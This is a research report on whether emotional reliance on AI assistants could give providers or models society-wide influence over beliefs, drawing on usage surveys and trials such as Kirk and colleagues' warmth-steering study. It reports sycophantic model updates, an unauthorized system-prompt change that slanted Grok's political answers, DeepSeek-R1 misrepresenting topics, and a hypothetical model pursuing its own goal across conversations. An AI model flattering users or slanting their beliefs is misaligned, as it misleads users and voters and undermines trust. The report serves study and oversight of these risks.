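# Whether mass emotional reliance on AI assistants could become society-wide influence over beliefs

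## The question, its terms and the five claims it rests on

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. More than a billion people use them, and some turn to them for comfort, advice and company as well as for work. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI sell friendship or romance outright. Much of the research on these habits is about whether they help or harm the individual user. This report considers whether these habits could also give the companies that run assistants, or the models themselves, influence over what whole populations believe and decide.

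In September 2026 Adam Johnson, a 40-year-old graphic designer in Morgantown, West Virginia, spent hours going over his midterm election ballot with ChatGPT. According to NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), he described his political beliefs and the issues he cared about, then worked through the candidates. He already used ChatGPT for meal plans and job hunting, though he considered it "just kind of a people pleaser."

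Nothing in that account suggests that Johnson relies on ChatGPT for comfort, but a neighbour might tell an assistant every evening about a bad day at work or a quarrel with a sister, then one night ask it whether to vote for the county's bond measure. If the answer is slanted, it may change the vote of someone the assistant has been comforting for months. If the same thing happened in ten million homes, with two or three companies supplying nearly all the assistants, a slant too slight for any one user to notice could decide a close vote, provided it ran the same way in most of those homes. Society-wide influence here means a shift in many people's beliefs or decisions in the same direction, large enough to change collective outcomes. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, told Marketplace's *Voters weigh doing their election homework with AI* (2026) that people are moving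 towards this mix of uses, with AI as therapist, personal adviser and source of political information.

### Emotional reliance and overreliance

Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Reliance to Overreliance*, define emotional reliance as the extent to which people turn to an AI for emotional support and help managing their feelings. They do not treat it as a problem in itself, since affection for a chatbot can be meaningful to a person without reducing their well-being or independence. They define emotional overreliance as reliance that has become compulsive or exclusive, or that reduces a person's autonomy. They use these qualities rather than the amount of reliance because a limit on the amount would require someone to decide how much comfort from an AI is too much. They also distinguish overreliance from harm, because compulsive reliance may cause no visible harm and a chatbot can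 also harm people who don't rely on it compulsively.

Their list of fourteen overreliant behaviours includes two that bear directly on influence. Some users treat the chatbot's personal advice as credible and trustworthy. Others let it settle emotionally important judgements, such as whether they are overthinking a relationship or had good reason to be upset. None of the fourteen behaviours concerns politics, so the argument still needs evidence that people who defer to a chatbot on personal matters would also defer to it on how to vote.

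The argument does not have to show that users are ill, because a contented user who is fond of an assistant and believes what it tells them would matter just as much for public opinion. There are presumably far more such users than people with emotional dependence, a much more severe condition that the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as involving craving, an unhealthy pattern of submission and self-deception. People also do not have to go looking for support. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that they are likely to come across it during routine use, for example when a conversation about a spreadsheet turns into one about their boss.

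Using an assistant as a source of facts has its own dangers, separate from those of emotional reliance. In October 2026 the nonprofit Innovating for the Public Good put voters' questions to seven chatbots. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports that 13.9% of the answers about how and when to vote were outdated or inaccurate, and that 5.9% contained errors that could mislead a voter. A wrong registration deadline does the same damage to a first-time user as to a devoted one.

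People also defer to assistants on plain reasoning problems. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes three experiments in which Shaw and Nave let 1,372 participants consult an AI during a reasoning test and varied whether its advice was right. Faulty advice made people less accurate than participants who had no AI, and consulting the AI raised their confidence even when it led them to wrong answers. Research on decision-making also calls this overreliance, meaning accepting a wrong output without questioning it. If people defer this readily without feeling any friendship towards the AI, then anyone who blames emotional reliance for influence has to show that it increases influence beyond this level.

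(Some users try to keep the two apart by hand. David Rand, who studies persuasion by AI at Cornell, told Marketplace of a standing instruction that tells the model it is there as an informational assistant and not as a support system. Rand says it changes the answers.)

### Training, memory and hidden instructions

Human confidants can also flatter, remember and take orders, but assistants differ in the scale at which they do so and in who controls them.

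An assistant's provider, the company that trains or runs it, starts with a model that has learned from a vast amount of text and then shapes how it responds. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process. Staff first train the model on examples of ideal responses. The model then writes its own responses, reward signals score them, and further training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The signals measure such things as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, along with several other changes. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it agreed with and flattered users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and judged that the clicks had probably made the sycophancy worse.

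The evidence that training on approval produces flattery is mixed. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, examined three large collections in which people had compared answers and picked the one they preferred. They took the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was the more agreeable one and subtracted the share in which it was the less agreeable one. The difference was 10.6 percentage points in one collection, 8.6 in another and 1.5 in the third, and ties were the most common result in all three. Much of the preference for agreement also appeared where the user was right, and so where agreeing was correct.

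When users made mistaken claims about morals or personal relationships, however, visitors to Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on rival answers, favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. Annotators in another project, which recruited from five countries to capture diverse values, slightly disfavoured it. So the preference for agreeable answers depends a good deal on whose ratings the provider collects, and users have no say in that.

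Memory is newer. ChatGPT gained it in April 2024 as a list of saved notes. A year later, OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* announced that it would also draw on all of a user's past conversations unless the user switched this off. OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes the version that it began releasing in June 2026, in which a background process goes through many chats and keeps an updated description of the user. Users can read a summary and correct it. OpenAI designed this version to work for hundreds of millions of people over several years. Most of OpenAI's examples are about camera gear and restaurants, but one is the instruction "don't bring up Stan again", and a person who confides in ChatGPT every evening will supply a lot of similarly personal material.

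Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 models the same questions with and without a matching profile of the user directly before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement, which means endorsing something that called for correction or challenge, by 6.97 percentage points. Earlier conversation full of personal details also raised it, even when the details were about somebody else. A long stretch of impersonal analytical text lowered it slightly. The users were synthetic and the researchers created the profiles, so the figure does not measure the effect of ChatGPT's memory in daily use. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that memory had worsened sycophancy in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect.

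The hidden instructions, called the system prompt, are the simplest part. The provider writes them, and the model receives them ahead of the user's words. Users normally never see them. Changing them requires no retraining, and the change can reach everyone on the product at once. OpenAI changed its system prompt late on a Sunday night to tone down its sycophantic update, before it began restoring the older model. A prompt change can just as easily make a model's behavior worse. In May 2025, at about 3:15 a.m., somebody altered the prompt of Grok, the assistant of Elon Musk's company xAI, so that it gave a specific response on a political topic. VentureBeat reported that xAI called the change unauthorized and promised to publish its prompts from then on. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), Grok's new instructions two months later were to assume that some media information is biased, and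 users complained of a tilt to the right.

### Where a common push could come from

The most obvious source is a provider that steers, meaning that it deliberately pushes users' beliefs in some direction. An owner, an employee with access or a government that pressures the company may make the choice to steer. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) cites the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which systematically misrepresents subjects such as the status of Taiwan, and an instruction that restricted what Grok said about Musk and President Trump. Steering is hard for users to spot because the provider knows far more than they do about what the system is for.

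Training can also give a model a bias that its provider neither chose nor noticed. The model might favour one moral outlook or, in the worse case, pursue a goal of its own across many conversations. Users would be unaware of the bias too, and it would appear in every conversation with that model.

Drift is an unchosen shift in many users' beliefs in the same direction, caused by habits that assistants share. Knox and colleagues cite the observation that language models tend to offer the average of what everyone wants, and suggest that companions built on such models could nudge people towards sameness. The line between drift and a model's own tendencies is blurred, but the practical difference is whether anything is aiming at the result. A model pursuing a goal might adapt when a correction got in its way, whereas drift should stop once somebody removes its cause.

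Sycophancy is a less clear case of society-wide influence than one might expect, because an agreeable assistant reinforces whatever each user already thinks. Knox and colleagues worry that this could lead individuals to eccentric beliefs, and they doubt that this effect and the pull towards sameness would simply cancel out. But the two affect a population very differently. Suppose a thousand voters are split evenly over a ballot measure, and flattery moves each of them two points towards their own side on a scale from 0 to 100. The two camps end up further apart and more certain, but the average stays the same and neither side gains a vote. If all the voters moved two points in the same direction, the average would move by two. The first result may be bad for a country, but it gives nobody control over what the country decides.

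### The argument in five claims

The case for society-wide influence can then be put like this:

1. Many people rely emotionally on a few assistants.
2. Reliance makes them easier to influence.
3. The influence pushes many of them the same way.
4. The effect lasts, and rival sources do not cancel it.
5. People and institutions lose the ability to notice and correct it.

Individual harm requires only claims 1 and 2. An assistant that talks a lonely man out of seeing a doctor harms him regardless of what it tells his neighbours, and a million such cases would be a serious public health problem even if they influenced people in different ways. Influence over a whole society also requires claims 3 and 4. Claim 5 would make that influence a route to gradual disempowerment, a slow and effectively irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces human participation.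 The full argument requires all five claims, so someone who gives each a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give the full argument about a 17% chance.

Surveys and providers' usage counts can test whether many people rely on a few assistants. But surveys record only what people will admit to, and each provider counts only the use of its own product.

Testing whether reliance makes people easier to influence requires an experiment that randomly assigns some people to form a bond with an assistant, then presents everyone with the same persuasive argument. A correlation would not be enough, because trusting people may both confide more and agree more. It is also not obvious that reliance has this effect. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* reports a study by Colombatto, Birch and Fleming in which people who attributed more intelligence to ChatGPT were more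 likely to take its advice, while those who attributed feelings to it were, if anything, slightly less likely to. This finding is also only a correlation, but it leaves open the possibility that people like a warm assistant without believing it more.

Researchers can test for a common direction with audits that put the same questions to assistants on behalf of many different users and compare the slant of the answers. Adam Berinsky, Chara Podimata and Charles Stewart III have begun to study chatbots' answers about elections. Hsu reports in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that they think it too early to reach definitive conclusions about systematic bias. If answers mostly follow each user's own leanings, sycophancy cannot be the source of the common push, and the argument has to rely on steering, a model's own tendencies or some other form of drift. Records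 of what providers have done with their prompts can show that steering is possible, but not that anyone's beliefs changed.

The easier half of claim 4 to test is whether an effect lasts, because researchers can question the same people again later. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) found that shifts in moral judgement were still there after 14 days. That is a long time for a brief conversation to have an effect, but it is short compared with an election campaign. Testing the other half requires studies in which people also hear from friends, newspapers and a competitor's assistant, followed by estimates of the remaining effect across a population.

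No experiment can settle whether a society has lost the ability to notice and correct such influence. The evidence consists of theory and case reports of how quickly people caught past changes. The sycophantic update of April 2025 can support either answer. OpenAI's automated tests and small user trial had looked good, and the company released the update although some of its expert testers felt that something was off. Within two days of the full release, it was clear that something had gone wrong, but the change was abrupt and people could compare it with the week before. Knox and colleagues expect effects on whole populations to appear only over longer periods and at larger scales. By then, there may be too few people who have not been talking to the same assistants to provide a comparison.

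## Surveys and usage counts: how many people rely on assistants emotionally

The first of the five claims is that many people rely emotionally on a few assistants. A great many people use these assistants, but it is hard to say how many use them for comfort. Published estimates range from about one user in 700 to one adult in three, depending on what the researchers counted.

### Users of any kind

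OpenAI announced in late September 2026 that ChatGPT had reached 1.2 billion weekly users, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек* (2026). The Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026) lists earlier company figures, including 800 million in October 2025. It also cites a Bloomberg report from early December of more than 100 million paying customers, including both consumers and businesses.

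Several other totals from this year sound similar but count different things. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that the billion active users OpenAI announced at the end of July included users of its programming tool, Codex. In the same week, PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reported that ChatGPT alone still had fewer than a billion weekly users, although its app had passed a billion monthly users in May. A monthly count includes people who open the app only once that month. Google's Gemini had 950 million monthly users in July, so its weekly audience was presumably smaller and ChatGPT's lead wider than the two headline numbers suggest.

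The counts for companion apps vary even more. Singapore Management University reports that Replika claims more than 42 million users and that Character.AI has about 20 million a month, over half of them under 24. *Positive psychology 4.0* puts Character.AI's users at 233 million, nearly twelve times as many, and describes them as "already forming deep emotional and/or romantic bonds" with the characters. The larger number probably includes everyone who ever opened an account, including people who tried a chatbot briefly and formed no deep bond with it.

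### Attachment in a week, comfort in a year

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimated that about 0.15% of weekly users and 0.03% of messages showed possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. This is a much narrower measure than use, because the company was looking for patterns such as exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations.

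ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% was 1.2 million people. The same rate applied to 1.2 billion users would give 1.8 million, but the rate may well have changed since. OpenAI published the estimate along with an update that trained the model to encourage contact with other people, which could have lowered the rate. The users are different too. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that people over 35 now send a larger share of messages in almost every country. The company also warned that its estimates could change materially as its methods improved.

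Signs this rare are difficult to count. OpenAI compares the problem to testing for a rare disease, where even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. Suppose that 1,000 users in a million are truly attached, and that an automated check finds 800 of them but also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the others. It flags about 1,800 people in all, or 0.18%, and more than half of them are not attached. In this invented example, a false-alarm rate of only 0.1% leads to an estimate nearly twice the true figure.

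The check may also miss a lot. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use* gives the volume of traffic in its title, and 0.03% of 2.5 billion messages is 750,000 a day. If all of those came from the 1.2 million flagged users, they averaged only four or five such messages each a week. A count that low would be consistent with a check that detects open declarations, such as telling ChatGPT that it is better company than real people. It might not count someone who talks to ChatGPT every night about work but never says anything like that.

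In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) surveyed a sample of 2,028 UK adults that matched the census. In the past year, 33% had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support, with 8% doing so weekly and 4% daily. The odds of any such use fell by about 2% with each year of age, so a 50-year-old's odds were a little over half those of a 20-year-old. Heavy users of AI were eleven times as likely as others to have used it in these ways.

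The UK has roughly 55 million adults, and 4% of them is 2.2 million people. So the number of people in the UK who use AI daily for company or comfort would exceed OpenAI's estimate of attached users worldwide. Both figures can be right, because they measure different things. Nguyen and colleagues distinguish emotional reliance from emotional overreliance, in which the assistant displaces other people. The survey question is about reliance, loosely defined, since one evening of idle social chat would qualify. OpenAI was looking for something close to overreliance. The survey also covers every AI product, while OpenAI can see only its own.

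The period that a survey or usage count covers also affects the result. If a hundred people each turned to an assistant for comfort during only one bad fortnight a year, all of them could truthfully say yes to a question about the past year, but a weekly count would include only about four of them on average.

Kirk and colleagues surveyed people who had joined a four-week trial of conversations with AI. People who dislike chatbots are unlikely to sign up for such a trial, whatever their age or sex, which probably makes the 33% somewhat too high. Embarrassment has the opposite effect, since some people won't tell a researcher that they confide in software.

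The weekly 8% is probably the most useful of these numbers for assessing influence. It would include someone who tells an assistant about every bad day at work, while OpenAI's 0.15% would include that person only if the habit had begun to replace contact with friends and family.

### What people bring to ChatGPT

Providers can also count conversations, which doesn't depend on what people will admit to. Researchers from OpenAI and MIT analysed ChatGPT conversations and found that emotional use was rare and that a small group of users accounted for a disproportionate share of it. An average doesn't show this concentration. If one message in a hundred is emotional, every user could be confiding a little, or one user in a hundred could be doing nothing else. Light reliance by everyone would be more useful to a provider that wanted to sway an election, while heavy reliance by a few would be more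 of a psychiatric concern.

OpenAI now publishes regular usage figures under the name Signals. They come from a monthly sample of a million messages on individual accounts, according to Search Engine Journal (2026). In September 2026, practical guidance, which includes tutoring and how-to advice, made up 28.1% of messages, writing 21.4% and seeking information 20.2%. Only 32.2% of messages were work-related. Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) reports that the work-related share fell steadily from July 2024 to the end of 2025.

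A shift from work to private use does not necessarily mean that more people are seeking comfort, since private use includes tasks like planning a holiday. These categories are also bad at showing when people do seek comfort. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts messages by purpose as well as topic, and labels a message "expressing" only if the user voices views or feelings without wanting information or action. "My sister isn't speaking to me" would fit that label, but if the same person asked "What should I text my sister?" a minute later, that message would count as a request for help, and its topic could easily be classed as writing or practical guidance.

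This may be why estimates of personal use differ so much. A 2025 study by OpenAI and Harvard researchers, summarised by United Nations University, classed 1.9% of messages as being about relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% as games and role-play. According to Clubic's *Près de 15% des conversations avec ChatGPT portent sur des conseils*, The New York Times reported in November 2026 on an internal OpenAI document that an employee had given to its reporter Kashmir Hill. The document put requests for life advice at about 15% of conversations. Nearly half of those concerned trouble with other people, according to Infobae's *Uno de cada siete chats de ChatGPT pide consejos de vida* (2026). That would be around 7% of all conversations, more than three times the 2025 study's share for relationships and personal reflection.

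Some of that gap could be real growth, but more of it is probably due to how broad the category "life advice" is. OpenAI has not published the document, and Infobae points out that its figures cannot show how many people ask for such advice, how often they ask, or whether they act on the answers. Ámbito's *Cerca del 15 % de los chats de ChatGPT piden consejos de vida* notes that Anthropic, which makes Claude, found a much lower share in its own data, where people sought personal guidance in about 6% of conversations.

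People outside the AI companies have had to rely on what users reveal. The Washington Post analysed 47,000 ChatGPT conversations that users had made public through shareable links, and Slashdot reports that in about 10% of them people talked about their emotions, role-played or sought social contact. This sample could understate how often people confide in ChatGPT, because few would publish their most painful conversations. It could also overstate it, if people are more likely to share strange or touching exchanges than routine work.

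| Who counted | What counts as a case | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | A UK adult reports using AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support | Past year | 33% of adults |
| Kirk and colleagues | The same, as a weekly habit | Every week | 8% of adults |
| OpenAI | A ChatGPT user shows possible signs of heightened attachment | One week | 0.15% of weekly users |
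| OpenAI's internal document, through Infobae | A conversation asks for life advice | Unpublished | About 15% of conversations |
| OpenAI and Harvard, through United Nations University | A message is about relationships or personal reflection | Up to June 2025 | 1.9% of messages |
| The Washington Post, through Slashdot | A publicly shared chat is emotional, social or role-play | June 2024 to August 2025 | About 10% of shared chats |

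The first three rows count people, and the others count conversations or messages. Converting those counts into a number of people requires knowing how they are spread across users.

### Teenagers and the rest of the world

Teenagers report far higher use than adults do. *Friend or Tool?*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites 2025 figures from the nonprofit Common Sense Media showing that 72% of US teenagers had tried AI companions and 52% used them regularly. These figures don't measure emotional reliance, since a teenager can regularly use a companion for jokes or interactive fiction without going to it when upset.

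The providers' data cannot confirm or correct this picture, because the Signals sample excludes anyone who gives an age under 18. The survey by Kirk and colleagues covered only adults. Two of the most careful sources therefore omit the age group with the highest reported use of companions, and today's 16-year-olds will be voting within a few years.

Geography is a similar problem. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that over half of ChatGPT's active users now mainly use a language other than English, most often Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic, and that user numbers have grown fastest, in relative terms, in countries with lower levels of human development. This is good evidence about who uses ChatGPT, but not about who confides in it. Eight percent of 1.2 billion weekly users would be 96 million people, more than fifty times the number that OpenAI's attachment rate would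 give. But it would be rash to assume that people in Lagos or São Paulo use assistants the way British adults do. Loneliness, the price of therapy and family attitudes to discussing private matters with strangers all vary by place, and any of them could push the rate up or down.

### Whether any of this is attachment

*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a sceptical review in the journal *Addictive Behaviors Reports*. Onour Impram of Marmara University, Attila Szabo of Széchenyi István University and their co-authors examined 12 studies of people's bonds with robots and chatbots, and compared what each study had measured with strict psychological definitions.

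In attachment theory, an attached person wants to stay close to the other, turns to them as a safe haven in distress, uses them as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when the two are apart. Liking someone and seeing them often is not enough. A behavioural addiction requires that the person has lost control of the habit, lets it crowd out other priorities or continues despite real harm. The reviewers concluded that the 12 studies do not establish either attachment or addiction. They found widely varying degrees of involvement and no single path from warm feelings to disorder, and they criticised researchers for using words such as "attachment", "dependence" and "addiction" for very different experiences. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, another 2026 review, also concludes that the evidence does not establish emotional dependency on companion AI as a clinical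 disorder.

The 12 studies provide only weak support for a strong conclusion in either direction. The reviewers lost the records of their original database search and had to reconstruct the set, which they do not claim is exhaustive. The set stops at 2025 and includes studies of physical robots as well as chatbots. Studies that did not show attachment may have measured it badly or not at all.

Still, the review is a good reason to distrust any headline that describes millions of users as addicts. It casts much less doubt on the claim that many people rely on assistants emotionally, because people can do so without having a clinical condition. One of the 12 studies surveyed students who used Replika. Dolan reports that 90% of them said they were lonely, and that 90% also felt moderate to high social support from the chatbot. These students had all chosen a companion app, so the percentages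 can't be applied to ChatGPT's users.

### A few providers

People who turn to AI for company or support mainly use general-purpose assistants. In the UK survey, 68% had used a general-purpose assistant such as ChatGPT, while 5% had used a companion product. These percentages presumably describe only the third of adults who had turned to AI for company or support, since 68% of all adults would be about twice that group. If so, roughly 22% of UK adults had used a general-purpose assistant this way and fewer than 2% had used a companion product. Character.AI also has far fewer users overall, with 20 million a month, which is less than 2% of ChatGPT's weekly audience. A bias in ChatGPT could therefore reach many more people who use AI for comfort than a bias in Character.AI could, even if the average Character.AI user is far more devoted.

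It is less certain how few companies share this audience. PYMNTS reports from its own research that 83% of AI users have tried ChatGPT at least once, but that doesn't show how many rely on it. Adding ChatGPT's 1.2 billion users to Gemini's 950 million would count people who use both twice. Still, two companies, OpenAI and Google, each reach about a billion people. OpenAI already sells access to its audience. Its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* reports tens of thousands of advertisers and a billion dollars in annualised revenue less than 200 days after ChatGPT began to carry advertisements.

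Worldwide totals are also the wrong scale for most political decisions. OpenAI does not operate in some countries, so its assistant could not shift beliefs worldwide in one direction. Assistants' influence on a national vote would depend on how emotional use is divided among providers in that country, which worldwide counts don't show. If half of a country's lonely voters confided in ChatGPT and half in Gemini, a slant in one would not reach half of those voters, and an opposite slant in the other might cancel it out.

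Users who stay with an assistant past the first weeks seem to settle in, though they could switch to a rival if they came to distrust it. OpenAI found that six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day than when they started and had doubled the number of different tasks they had tried. Memory probably makes leaving harder still, because someone who has told their assistant about a quarrel with their sister would have to explain it again to a new one.

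## Experiments over weeks: how attachment to an assistant forms

Usage counts show that people keep coming back to an assistant, but not why. Someone who talks to ChatGPT every evening may have grown attached because of how it behaves, or may have been lonely long before installing it. To separate these explanations, researchers have to randomly assign what each person talks to and follow them over time. Four trials have done this, lasting between five days and four weeks. They suggest that an assistant's manner can produce some attachment in ordinary adults, though the average effects are modest and several expected effects did not appear.

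### A dial for warmth

The most informative of these trials comes from Kirk and colleagues, a team based mainly at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government research body. They varied a model's relationship-seeking behaviour, meaning the things it does to build a bond with the user, such as joking, simulating emotion, claiming life experiences and disclosing more about itself over time. If a user mentioned a bad day at work, a strongly relationship-seeking model might reply that it had been worrying about them, while a relationship-avoiding one might list ways to handle a difficult manager.

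A system prompt can ask for either manner, but users can talk a model out of its instructions, so the researchers used a steering vector. A language model converts text into long lists of numbers and passes them through many layers of calculation before it produces the next word. A steering vector is one more list of numbers, which researchers add to the model's own at a chosen layer while it is running. Kirk and colleagues trained theirs on nearly 16,000 examples, each of which paired a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. Training adjusted the vector until adding it made the relationship-seeking reply more likely and subtracting it made that reply less likely. If A is the model's numbers at the chosen layer and v is the vector, the steered model carries on from

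A + λv

where λ is the dose. At λ = 0 the model, Meta's Llama-3.1-70B, behaves as usual. The trial used doses of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. For short, a model with a dose above zero is "warm" here and one with a dose below zero is "cold".

The dial's effect was stable. When simulated users told the model mid-conversation to talk like a close friend, or to act more like a tool, its behaviour at doses of ±1.5 shifted by less than a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale. Models with only a prompt shifted by about four points. But turning up the dial also made the model more sycophantic. It scored 36.9% on a sycophancy test at a dose of −1.5 and 88.6% at 1.5, so any effect of warmth in this trial could partly come from the model agreeing with users more.

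The 2,028 UK adults in the main trial talked to their model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned the dose, whether the person discussed emotional matters or UK policy, and whether the model remembered earlier conversations. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. People were not randomly assigned to the long or short trial, so comparisons between the two groups are weaker evidence than comparisons within either.

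### Less liking, more sadness at parting

Psychologists who study addiction distinguish liking something from wanting it, because people sometimes keep wanting what they no longer much enjoy. Kirk and colleagues looked for the same pattern.

After the first conversation, people rated warm models 11 points more engaging than cold ones on a scale from 0 to 100, but by the twentieth the gap had shrunk to 4 points. Ratings of warm models fell by about 0.17 points per session, while ratings of cold models rose by about 0.19. People never found the warm models more helpful than the cold ones.

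The main measure of wanting was separation distress. Every Friday, participants rated their agreement with a statement that they felt sad the week's conversations were over. Over the month, ratings were 6.04 points higher with warm models than with cold ones. They also rose by 1.92 points a week across all the models, and a little faster with warm ones. Most of the rise came in the final week, when people were about to lose the model altogether, so it may have reflected sadness at parting more than a steadily growing need. Over the same weeks, people felt less and less understood by the model, and that decline was also steeper with warm models.

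Kirk and colleagues measured reliance by asking whether people wished they could discuss problems with the model between sessions, and whether they had used its information or acted on its advice. Warm models raised reliance by 2.71 points, which only just reached statistical significance. The subject of the conversations had about three times as large an effect. The table gives the differences they found, in points out of 100. These are averages over the month, except for future intentions, which they compared at the end.

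| Measure | Warm model instead of cold | Emotional topics instead of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Model is engaging | +7.40 | +0.55 (not significant) |
| Model is helpful | +0.22 (not significant) | −4.34 |
| Feeling understood | +10.34 | +3.52 |
| Reliance | +2.71 | +8.61 |
| Comfort sharing personal thoughts | +2.47 | +6.66 |
| Intention to seek AI company in future | +5.83 | +7.50 |
| Model is more like a friend than a tool | +14.48 | +5.72 |

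The gap in reliance between emotional and policy conversations also grew, from 7.21 points in the first week to 10.06 in the fourth. This suggests that making assistants more businesslike may do little to reduce reliance. A colder ChatGPT would probably seem less like a friend, but people who kept discussing their marriages and health worries with it might rely on it nearly as much.

More warmth did not always mean more attachment. Most effects peaked at a dose of 0.5 and weakened at 1, where the model seems to have put some people off. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 for relationship-seeking behaviour and found that it had risen by almost a point a year on a ten-point scale. The median 2025 model corresponded to a dose of 0.28, below the peak.

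At the end, participants learned that the servers would shut down and could finish at once or spend extra, unpaid time saying goodbye to their model. Forty-four percent said goodbye. The odds were about double those in the group that had only one conversation, so politeness alone does not explain the goodbyes. However, people with the coldest model also said goodbye often, and the overall difference between warm and cold models was not significant.

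Averages can hide a minority who react badly, so Kirk and colleagues also sorted participants by their individual trends. For 45.2%, liking for the model and distress at separation from it rose together, and for 18.1% both fell. Another 13.8% came to like the model more without becoming more distressed at separation. The remaining 23.0% liked it less over the weeks but became more distressed at separation, a pattern the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. One additional person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm model instead of a cold one. There was one additional case for every 11 people when the researchers compared those discussing emotional matters with a warm model to those discussing policy with a cold one.

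One in 23 is an increase of about four percentage points, which would be about 40 million people if it applied to a billion users. But the main classification depends only on the direction of each trend, so somebody whose sadness rose slightly while their enjoyment fell slightly is in the same group as somebody who can't stop using the assistant. Being in that group is a warning sign, but it is far from the clinical conditions that the sceptical reviewers of attachment research had in mind.

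The month of conversations also did little for people's wellbeing. Warm models raised mood by 2.53 points right after a conversation, but this effect shrank over the weeks. On standard questionnaires about depression, anxiety, loneliness and social ties, the difference between warm and cold models was practically zero. For emotional health, the 95% confidence interval ran from −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations, so the trial rules out even a fairly small average benefit or harm. People who discussed their feelings ended the month in slightly worse emotional health than people who discussed government policy. Compared with the group that had one conversation, the policy group seemed to have improved and the emotional group to have stayed level, so the emotional conversations more likely failed to help than caused harm.

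### Beliefs about AI, and about policy

The trial also changed participants' beliefs about AI. At the end of the month, people who had talked to a warm model scored 4.93 points higher than people who had talked to a cold one on a set of questions about whether AI is really conscious, has emotions, is self-aware and can feel pleasure or pain. They scored 11.01 points higher on whether AI seems conscious. Most participants still thought that AI was not conscious. Among people who had a single conversation, the difference in belief was 0.88 points and not significant.

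Kirk and colleagues conclude that people need repeated contact before they generalise from one AI to AI as a whole. That may be right, but the group with one conversation answered these questions about a month after it, while the others answered on the day of their last session, so a single conversation might have had an effect that wore off. The researchers also asked about consciousness only at the end, so the 4.93-point difference could come from warm models raising the belief, cold models lowering it, or both.

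Even so, beliefs about whether AI is conscious shifted in one direction across a broad sample of adults, and the question may become politically important if people start to argue over rights for AI. Nobody had instructed the models to argue that they were conscious. If assistants in general are becoming warmer, their users' beliefs could drift the same way without any provider intending it. This belief is unusual, though, because a model's own behaviour looks like evidence about it. The same mechanism might have no effect on beliefs about immigration or income tax, since a model's jokes and confidences are not evidence about either.

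Participants in the policy conversations rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after each conversation, in which the model always argued in favour. The paper does not report the results of these ratings. There were also weekly tasks in which the model discussed moral dilemmas with participants and talked to them about giving part of a £5 bonus to charity, but the paper leaves those results to a separate manuscript. The researchers therefore collected the data needed to test whether a warm model is more persuasive than a cold one, but the published results cover only attachment, wellbeing and beliefs about AI.

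### Repetition counts for more than memory

In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, whether the model remembered its users had no significant effect on how much they liked it or on their wellbeing, although they clearly noticed the difference. Memory did make the model seem slightly more like a friend.

In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly at Google DeepMind. In their trial, 992 people spent 15 to 20 minutes a day for five days asking a model for advice about their relationships, such as how to set boundaries or repair a strained friendship. One group's model received summaries of the earlier conversations. Another group's received a profile based on a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand. The control group's model was given no information about them.

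Closeness grew by about 0.19 standard deviations with each session, equally in all three groups. People also found the model more competent and more useful over time, regardless of what it knew about them. They described their conversations as deeper and more intimate. A count of personal details in their messages showed that people whose model had a memory disclosed more as the sessions went by, although they did not report doing so.

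Closeness may build for several days and then decline, which would reconcile this growth with the earlier finding that people felt less understood each week. Kirk and colleagues first asked about attachment at the end of the first week, after five conversations, which is the point at which the DeepMind trial ended.

After the fifth session, participants took a test of overreliance. The model suggested alternative uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed that part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. People with a personalised model accepted no more of the impossible suggestions than the control group did. Those whose model had a memory accepted about half a plausible suggestion more, but the researchers treat this result as exploratory and did not correct it for multiple comparisons. Because everyone took the test only after five days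 of conversation, it can't show whether those conversations had made people more credulous.

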